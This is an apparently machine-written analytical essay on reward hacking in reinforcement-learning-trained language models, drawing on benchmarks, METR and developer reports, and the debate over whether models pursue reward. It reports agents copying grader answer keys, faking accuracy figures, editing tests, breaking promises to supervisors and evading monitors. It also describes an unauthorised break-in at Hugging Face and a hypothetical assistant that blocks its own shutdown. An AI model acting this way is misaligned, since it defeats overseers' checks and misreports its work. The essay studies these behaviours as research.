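Among large released models, the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two share an architecture and pretraining, but V3 was then trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave both the same computer tasks and counted how often each took an illegitimate shortcut. V3 did so in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

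The benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, and the agent gets a command line, Python and 15 minutes. An honest solution always exists. In one log task, the honest solution takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 model used two by finding the grader's file of precomputed answers and copying them. In a pipeline task, R1-Zero read the submission checker, found that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

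Fixed rules flag such behaviour in the logs, and a run can count as both correct and an exploit. Some of the labels are debatable, because about 24% of exploits involved reading answers or hints left near the task, and the general instructions didn't tell agents to leave those files alone. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. Finding none in 50 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, ten times V3's exploit rate.

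Each model attempted ten instances of each task family, plus 35 chains in which later steps used the results of earlier ones. If each step and each chain counts as one observation, each model has about 275 observations, of which roughly two are exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. However, Thaman also lists a rate above zero for V3 in all four task families, which two exploits can't produce, and doesn't explain the mismatch. The evidence for an overall gap is therefore stronger than the evidence for a gap in every family.

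### Why the comparison is observational

Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining, not only in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's rate, but fine-tuning on good examples, which R1-Zero didn't receive, may also have lowered V3's by teaching it to do the work as described. Testing the shared base model wouldn't easily separate these explanations, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions and would probably fail most of the tasks, whether it tried to do the work or exploit the grader.

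A second set of comparisons found smaller effects in the same direction. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open-weight models, each with an earlier model and a related model that had more reinforcement learning. It used eight settings, such as a sales job in which the agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited the settings more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms.

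The smallest increase came from the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from the outputs of two models trained with reinforcement learning and may have picked up some of their behavior. In the DeepSeek pair, R1's rate was 56% higher than V3's, much less than the 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero in Thaman's benchmark. The tasks differ, but R1-Zero also skipped the fine-tuning and preference training that R1 went through, which may explain part of its high rate.

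The increase was much larger in coding settings (301% on average) than elsewhere (43%). That fits the heavy use of code in reinforcement learning, but differences in the models' ability could also explain part of the gap. One setting counted as coding was a data-entry job with a missing task description, where the agent could invent an answer to satisfy the checker. Some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough to do this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't determine how much of the gaming in frontier models came from exploits that training had rewarded, and how much came from the general style of reasoning it taught.

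### Thirteen models, harder tasks and a hardened environment

The table gives Thaman's results for all 13 models. Success means the work passed the hidden checks, whether or not the agent took a shortcut.

| Model | Success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
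| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Thaman points out that within each of the four companies, the models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning have higher exploit rates. The evidence is weakest for Anthropic, where the comparison is between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By Thaman's definition, training for the Claude 4.5 models also includes reinforcement learning, as part of a broader process. A model can therefore go through some reinforcement learning and still exploit these tasks very rarely.

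The hard tasks have two to ten times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits, but the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls, up from 12 on the standard tasks. Every model exploited the hard tasks more, although the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be significant individually. R1-Zero's rate was 23 times V3's on standard tasks and about six times V3's on hard ones, while the gap in percentage points widened from 13.3 to 18.4. Any estimate of the factor by which reinforcement learning multiplies hacking therefore depends heavily on task difficulty.

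Exploits also became much more common in chains of five or more steps. An agent can check its work on the first four steps, but the grader tests the fifth against criteria the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive once the agent can no longer check its work.

Changing the environment made exploits much rarer without any retraining. Thaman randomised details of the intermediate files, verified each step, protected the grader more strictly and removed the agent's access to unnecessary files. Together these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The standard rates in the table average only 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably includes other runs.) Protecting the grader was the most effective single change, but alone it only cut the rate to 3.8%.

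### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Other measures give much higher rates because they count something different. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. In the working-days example, this would mean changing one expected answer from 5 to 6 while leaving the description alone. A correct function would then fail, and any function that passed would have to violate the specification, so researchers can identify hacks without reading the code.

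GPT-5, the strongest model in that 2025 study, cheated on 76% of repository-repair tasks in which one expected test answer had been altered. When the tests required two incompatible results, it cheated on 54%. On short programming problems with one altered answer, it cheated on 2.9%. No model could pass any of these tasks honestly, so the rates don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work. If 5% of a developer's tasks had broken tests, and a model cheated on 54% of those and on nothing else, its overall rate would be 2.7%.

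The wording of the instructions could matter more than the task. On short problems whose tests conflicted with the specification, GPT-5's rate of exploiting the tests fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and report flawed tests. The loosest version asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests. A model that special-cased a test was therefore obeying half of a contradictory request, and it is debatable whether that counts as cheating.

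Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests on the repository tasks, which reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but hurt performance on the original, solvable versions. Letting the agent give up and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the incompatible tests from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### Exploits found during other tests

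*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes exploits that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, came across while measuring models' capabilities. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30% or higher. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

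The two rates also came from different detection methods. On RE-Bench, METR's staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the affected task families. On HCAST, where scores can't go above 1, another language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model, both found the same two hacks, the language model alone found two more, and the high-score method alone found one more. METR concluded that its counts might be far too low.

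*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, treats METR's cases as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of prevalence. That seems right for the rates, but METR's comparison with people is still informative. The people who tried its tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had hacked in a similar way. However, these people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

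The model receives no reward from these tests, so, as METR acknowledges, they don't measure reward hacking in the strict sense. An exploit in a test is evidence of what the model learned during training, and the strength of that evidence depends on how similar the test is to the training environment.

### When cheating changes the measurement

By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements unusable for a leading model. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different estimates:

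| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success overestimates one that couldn't. Leaving out the runs with cheating left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

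METR also detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or source code containing the expected answer. METR cautions that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Rates in developers' system cards

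Developers publish the results of their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A summary titled *Reward Hacking* gives the figures from Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that required operating a graphical interface, Mythos Preview hacked 13.3% of the time without such a prompt and 3.8% with it. Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

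The newer model's rates are lower on the same kind of task, and this comparison is more useful than one between rates from different companies' tests. But a developer's own figures can be wrong. Anthropic (2025) had to correct the impossible-task results in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this general finding doesn't provide a hacking rate.

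OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a comparison based on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This category is broader than grader exploits, so the flags don't measure how often either model exploits its grader. The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's violations, which could explain part of the difference. The card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often.

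OpenAI's other evaluations also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries, and its tests of evasion mostly instructed the model to evade, so a real improvement is plausible. But METR had warned in its report on Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that later models had learned to avoid detection, and flag counts alone are not enough to tell this from a real improvement.

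### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of the agents' cybersecurity skills. Agents under evaluation can therefore go well beyond editing a test file. OpenAI says in its card for Astra that it afterwards introduced strict controls on training and evaluations to address vulnerabilities the incident had exposed.

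A single incident can't show how often models hack. The evaluation also tested skill at breaking into computer systems, so an agent that looked for weaknesses was partly doing what the task required, though it had no permission to attack a real company.

The incident is also weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. Training that rewarded getting around restrictions could lead to such an attack, but an agent could also work out during the test that breaking in would help. Measuring the effect of training would require running the same evaluation on a version of the model from before reinforcement learning.

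### Whether hacking has increased

The tasks, tools and detection methods all changed between 2025, when hacks were found in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs, and the Hugging Face attack in 2026, so these results can't establish a steady rise in hacking. More capable models, more tool use and closer scrutiny could each raise the number of reported hacks even if models were no more inclined to hack.

A model has to be capable enough to carry out an exploit, as the data-entry job showed, but capability doesn't explain everything. In Thaman's benchmark, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about equally often (87.9% and 88.5%), but o3 exploited the standard tasks 11.8% of the time and Opus 4.5 never did. V3 and R1-Zero also had fairly similar success rates, at 77.8% and 81.2%. Success rates are an imperfect measure of honest ability because a shortcut can produce correct work, but differences in capability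 probably don't explain most of the gap in these models' exploit rates.

Tool use can't explain differences within Thaman's benchmark either, because every model had the same tools. But it probably explains part of the change since the time when models worked mainly as chatbots. A model can edit tests only if it can open them, so giving it access to files can raise its hacking rate from zero. Running models for longer may have a similar effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested exploited their settings more with high reasoning effort than with low, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them.

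Hacking rates are harder to correct when they come from a subset of runs that received closer scrutiny. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) collected 456 human-labelled records from more than 31,000 public agent runs, and 69% of those records contained hacking. That rate can't be applied to all the runs, because the 456 were a selected subset and included some hacks that people had deliberately elicited. If none of the other runs contained a hack, the overall rate would be about 1%, but the true figure could be much higher.

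Zheng and colleagues also found that a detector's accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it has. Their system, which used evidence from the computers running the benchmark, classified runs with 96% accuracy, while a detector that read only transcripts reached 36%. In one task, an agent that copied leaked answers received the same score as one that solved the problem from the supplied data. Better records could therefore reveal hacks that earlier evaluators had counted as successes.

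The best way to check for a trend is to test old and new models on the same tasks, with the same tools and detector. Thaman's results come close to this. Among OpenAI's models, the exploit rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to zero for the two Claude 4.5 models. These results suggest that exploits really did become more common when companies began training reasoning models, but that the increase didn't continue at every company. The newest models Thaman tested date from late 2025, so we can't tell from these results which pattern Sol and Astra follow.

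## Deciding whether a reward-hacking model is pursuing reward

A hack rate measures how often a model exploits its grader, but not what the model would do if the grader changed. Suppose training has taught a model to hardcode the answers in the working-days task. The model may have learned only that habit, or it may have learned to pursue passing tests or reward itself. All three would produce the same lookup table, so evaluators have to change the task to tell them apart.

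| Change to the task | Habit of hardcoding | Goal of passing tests | Goal of getting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hardcodes | Hardcodes | Hardcodes |
| Hardcoding stops working, but the model can edit the tests | Still hardcodes | Edits the tests | Edits the tests |
| The model learns that a reviewer now decides the reward, not the tests | Hardcodes | Hardcodes | Tries to satisfy the reviewer |
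| The model can change its recorded score while the tests still fail | Hardcodes | Hardcodes | Changes the score |

A habit of hardcoding and a goal of passing tests both lead to specification gaming, the form of reward hacking in which a model finds unintended solutions. A model with a goal of getting reward would also have a reason to tamper with the scoring process.

### Turner's case that reward only shapes the network

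Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people confuse what training does with what the trained agent pursues when they assume that a capable enough agent would try to maximise its reward. Many people who worried about reinforcement learning made this assumption, and Turner says he did too, even while doing a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

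Turner's argument starts from how an update changes the network. In the policy-gradient formula, reward only multiplies a change to the network, and that change strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. In his example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the update strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up".

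Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these updates. It could now press the button itself, but its training has never reinforced choosing actions for the updates they cause. Knowing what the button does therefore gives the robot no reason to press it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something the agent must enjoy.

The argument allows for exceptions. If a person eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the resulting reward may strengthen that thought as well as the habit of going to the pizza shop. Similarly, an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward could come to make more decisions for that reason. Turner argues that anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain how the reward-focused thoughts arose.

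Turner also answers two common arguments for the opposite view. One cites theorems that certain learning algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Those theorems assume, roughly, that the agent explores everything, which real agents don't do. Turner notes that a person who learned by exploring everything would inevitably take cocaine.

The other argument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for pursuing reward, the goal, or red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things.

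This reply is convincing if the grader has no flaws, but with a flawed grader, a model can get reward without doing the intended task. On a hard coding problem with weak tests, hardcoding earns reward and an honest attempt usually doesn't, so training disfavours the goal of doing the task properly. But passing the tests and getting reward still coincide, so training on that problem can't favour the goal of passing the tests over the goal of getting reward, or vice versa.

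### The test for a reward optimizer

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward. This definition is behavioural, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

A partial preference for reward would not be enough, because Turner expects intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, as people seem to. He guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, though he doesn't claim that pleasure is the same thing as reward in the brain.

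In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards and don't learn a model of the world to plan with. PPO is his example, and GRPO works in a similar way. The essay therefore covers the usual ways of training language models, but the note doesn't restrict what kind of algorithm the trained network might end up running.

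### An inner algorithm that follows the reward

Gwern Branwen, whose takeover story came up earlier, objects on exactly this point. A policy-gradient method may train a network that contains a reward-optimizing algorithm of its own. His example uses two levers, one of which pays 1 and the other 0:

1. Train a simple network with no inputs, and it learns to pull the left lever, which pays.
2. Swap the payoffs. The network keeps pulling left until more training undoes the habit.
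3. Now train a network with a memory, show it the payoffs it has received, and swap the levers repeatedly during training.
4. Freeze its parameters and swap the levers again. It pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches.

The network's weights are frozen, so it must be using the payoffs to decide what to do. This shows that policy gradient can produce more than fixed habits. But the whole task is to pull the paying lever, so the network never has to choose between reward and the task. Branwen notes that a one-line rule could replace the trained network, so tracking rewards needn't involve much planning.

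The network with a memory could also see its payoffs. Language models normally don't see the reward they get in training, but a coding agent often sees test results, and under RLVR those may closely match the reward. Such an agent could learn to try something else whenever the visible tests fail, which is the equivalent of lever-switching.

In a later comment, Branwen called the methods Turner discussed narrow and largely obsolete, and wrote that humans and language models do optimize reward. The lever example supports only the weaker claim that reward can become a target, and by Branwen's own account this depends on the system, the data and the amount of training.

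### Agents that plan, and developers who select

Turner's restriction leaves out agents that search through possible futures. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, picks its moves partly by exploring how the game might continue. Branwen cites it as a system that does optimize reward. Turner disagrees, because the search mostly relies on a learned estimate of how good each position is. The system may therefore be pursuing something that accompanied reward during training, such as winning.

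Branwen answered that with enough search the program would reach finished games, whose real results would correct any errors in the network's estimates, so the system as a whole would be optimizing reward. He added that such Go programs give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because their reward depends only on winning, not on the margin. He is probably right about AlphaZero, since the rules of the game identify the winning positions. But in AlphaZero's training a won game and a reward always coincide, as the lever's payoff and the task did. A closer parallel in a language model would be written reasoning that compares several answers by how a grader would score them.

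Another reply, from a 2023 forum post, is that developers keep the training methods that yield high reward and drop the others, so they might select for reward-maximising agents even if ordinary updates don't produce them. Turner thought this pressure was probably too weak. His red-object point also applies, because a method that trains useful habits can score as well as one that trains the model to pursue reward. However, developers want one model to do well on many kinds of task, and a general strategy like pursuing reward might have an advantage there.

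### Why varied training might favour thinking about the grader

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns that idea into a mathematical model. It sorts rollouts into those in which the AI reasons about getting reward and those in which it just does the task. Each type has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and practice in one environment can also raise the success rate in others. The mathematical model tracks which type becomes more common through training.

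In a single environment, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts out more successful or improves quickly enough to catch up. Suppose 1% of rollouts begin by working out what the grader checks, and these pass 60% of the time while the rest pass 50%. Under the selection rule from earlier sections, each round multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 1.2, so it would appear in about half of rollouts after 25 rounds. If it gave no advantage, it would stay at 1%.

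Adding environments can favor reasoning about reward because a model can ask what the grader will check in coding, mathematics and essays, whereas a trick for one kind of test may work nowhere else. In the simulations, the less often a model reasoned about reward at the start, the more varied its training had to be before such reasoning took over. The boundary at which it took over was close to a straight line when both quantities were plotted on logarithmic scales.

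This result fills a gap in Turner's argument by giving a reason why reward-focused thoughts might grow once they exist. But it assumes that thinking about reward helps on average and that it carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post warns against taking the details seriously and proposes experiments to measure both effects in small models. A commenter pointed out that reasoning about reward also has a drawback. If it works only when the model already has the ordinary skill, improving that skill directly during training may work better.

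### Turner's revision in 2025

In an essay dated December 19, 2025, Turner responded to people who kept asking whether reward hacking by language models had proved him wrong. He wrote that "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming and reward optimization, in which a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that calculates it. He thinks nearly all the hacking observed so far is specification gaming, which the 2022 essay wasn't about.

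Turner (TurnTrout online) had made a similar point in a comment on OpenAI's reward-hacking research. He accepted that the results showed a model optimizing in some sense, but said it was optimizing for something like passing the tests.

Not everyone uses these terms this way. In a review of the 2022 essay, Olli Järviniemi agreed that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue reward. But he counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test hacks as an example of reward-seeking, while Turner counts them as specification gaming. Editing a test file is even harder to classify. If the tests alone determine the reward, they are part of the reward function, so changing them is tampering with it. But a model might edit the file simply because it had learned that doing so makes the tests pass.

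Turner also withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that a pursuit of reward would have to form early in training, when an agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. But pretraining exposes language models to text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning, so reward-focused thoughts can be present from the first reinforcement learning update. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Stories about AI systems that crave reward might also teach a model to behave that way, and he suspects that developers could train a reward optimizer quite easily if they wanted to.

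He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. His first prediction fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication describes a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it picks more reward without the task done over the task done without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in diverse contexts.
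- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or from demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

His second prediction fails only if there is also evidence that the behaviour didn't come from stereotypes about AI. Such evidence could be that the behaviour appears in a model that wasn't trained on text about AI, that it persists after those stereotypes are removed, or that a credible analysis traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

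No published result seems to have met the first set of conditions by October 2026, so both predictions still stand. Some results nearly meet one condition but fail another. For example, the number-puzzle model that nearly always overrode its test had first learned from demonstrations of hacking, and it never faced a direct choice between reward and the task.

The third condition also makes the predictions narrower than the original claim. A model that always did whatever it expected a grader to reward, but never tampered with the scoring process, would be a reward optimizer under the 2022 definition, yet it would not contradict the predictions.

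### Rare tampering and wider misbehaviour

Turner's main experimental evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was clearly broken. A model that strongly preferred reward to everything else should have modified it far more often, if it noticed the opportunity.

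A rate of 8 in 33,000, or about one in 4,100, is low for a model that is seeking reward, but it is high enough for tampering to occur repeatedly during training. At that rate, a training run with 76,800 rollouts would contain about 19 cases. If tampering raised the score, training would reinforce it each time, regardless of why the model tried it. Turner also acknowledges that the experiment tested only tampering, not whether a model chooses ordinary actions because they bring reward.

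MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding models for overt reward hacks during training also made them misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. This is hard to explain if a model has learned only a habit of editing one kind of test file. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also cites their work.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. That would explain cheating on other graded tasks, but it less obviously explains misbehaviour that nobody rewards. Another possible explanation is that the model has learned to act as the kind of character that cheats, much as the fictional documents about Claude changed what Claude-like models did. The spread of misbehaviour is therefore evidence that hacking can teach a model something broad,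 but not that it teaches a desire for reward.

### What models write about their graders

One place to look for a model's motive is its written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen. They found that such reasoning became more common during parts of the capability training of o3 and newer OpenAI models, in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment.

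Højmark and colleagues, who work at the same two organisations, later counted this reasoning in two copies of o3 from its training run. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the copies mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how typical the behaviour was.

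Turner warns that even an explicit mention of reward is ambiguous. "To get higher reward, I should do X" may mean that the model values reward for its own sake. It may also be a loose way of saying "to do well", a phrase that the model picked up from text about AI, or a description of a means to some other goal.

A transcript can also omit some of a model's reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This experiment gives better evidence than a transcript would that the representation affected what the model did.

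### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid the ambiguity of written reasoning. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker's behaviour should therefore change when that belief changes.

Telling the model about the grader in a prompt doesn't work well, because the model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice, which is reward-seeking that looks like its opposite. The team therefore taught models the beliefs through fine-tuning on fictional documents, such as memos and news articles:

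1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the alternative.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

The documents give the grader and another party conflicting preferences. If they gave only the grader's preference, a helpful model might follow it because it inferred that users wanted the same thing. The documents also never show a model acting on either preference, so a model can't simply copy the behaviour.

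The team measures the result as a difference in log-odds:

gap = log(r₁/(1 − r₁)) − log(r₂/(1 − r₂)),

where r₁ is how often a copy uses the style when the grader prefers it, and r₂ is how often a copy uses the same style when the other party prefers it. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds keep the measure useful when a style is already very common or very rare, since the raw percentages then have little room to move.

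To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b also leaned towards the grader, and training had shifted the model towards users. The method is therefore better at showing a change in influence than at showing which party has the most influence overall.

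### From early to late o3

The team then tested four copies of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run focused on capabilities. Averaged over three coding styles and 14 sets of tasks, the copies increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later copies had merely become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

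Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
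| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and 68 in the late one. A goal of simply finishing the job can't explain the late copy's results, because it should have led the model to break the promise in both conditions. The late copy showed a similar pattern in a task that gave it an incentive to falsify a report.

The late copy was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion didn't make it less honest. Its behavior changed a lot in the other condition, where it learned that the grader rewarded honesty and mostly kept its promise.

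These copies had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The figures also come from one training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The team also had to adjust its method many times before it worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model could mean little. Differences between the documents could favour one party, but they wouldn't easily explain why later copies responded more, because every copy learned from the same documents.

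### Hackers that also learned to follow the grader

The comparison most directly relevant to specification gaming used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RLVR on coding tasks. Both gpt-oss-120b and the open model Kimi K2.5 had learned to pass these tasks by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues' fictional documents never mentioned editing tests.

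The models seem to have learned more than that trick, because their choice between list comprehensions and for-loops, two ways of building a list in Python, came to depend much more on the grader. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5.

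This weakens the view that observed hacking is only a collection of habits. A model that starts by gaming one kind of test can come to follow graders on unrelated matters. The effect clearly varies in size between models, and two examples can't show how often it happens.

But the result doesn't establish reward optimization in Turner's sense either. The definition used by Højmark and colleagues includes a model that satisfies graders to protect some other goal. On the coding-style tasks, Redwood's models could do the job properly and still please the grader, so they never had to choose between reward and the task. The honesty test on o3 came closer to that choice, since the late copy mostly left the job unfinished when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But a result from two kinds of task can't show that a model reliably prefers reward, or that it values reward for its own sake. The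 evidence now favours the view that at least some heavily trained coding models have learned to work out what the grader wants and to give it considerable weight, which is something between a habit and pursuing reward for its own sake.

### What depends on the answer

A specification gamer exploits the flaws that its tasks present. If a developer hides the tests in the working-days task and the model knows no other trick, the model has to attempt the calculation. The developer can estimate the risk by listing flaws and measuring exposure, as described earlier.

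A reward optimizer would have reason to attack any scoring process it could reach. If the tests were hidden, it might look for the program that runs them, the file that stores the score, or a way to mislead the person who reviews the results. Fixing one flaw would not remove its reason to look for another, so a developer would have to protect every step between output and reward, including steps that no model had attacked before. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents went far outside their task's own files, but that attack alone isn't enough to tell whether they were pursuing reward.

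Tests of alignment would also be less informative for a model that pursues reward. The late copy of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and an evaluator who saw only those results would have thought it fairly trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues worry most about settings with weak or no oversight, because the grader that a reward-pursuing model follows may then be mistaken or missing. A model that worked honestly out of habit would not depend on a grader in this way.

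The same dependence gives developers some control while the grader works properly, as the fall from 87% to 9% shows. This lasts only while the model believes the grader will check its work and reward the right behavior. A model that satisfies graders only to protect another goal would have no reason to continue once they could no longer affect that goal.

Specification gaming may be as serious a problem as pursuing reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off, all without tampering with its reward signal. How far ahead a model plans may therefore matter as much as whether it pursues reward, because a model that plans toward a badly specified goal would also have an incentive to get past a safeguard.

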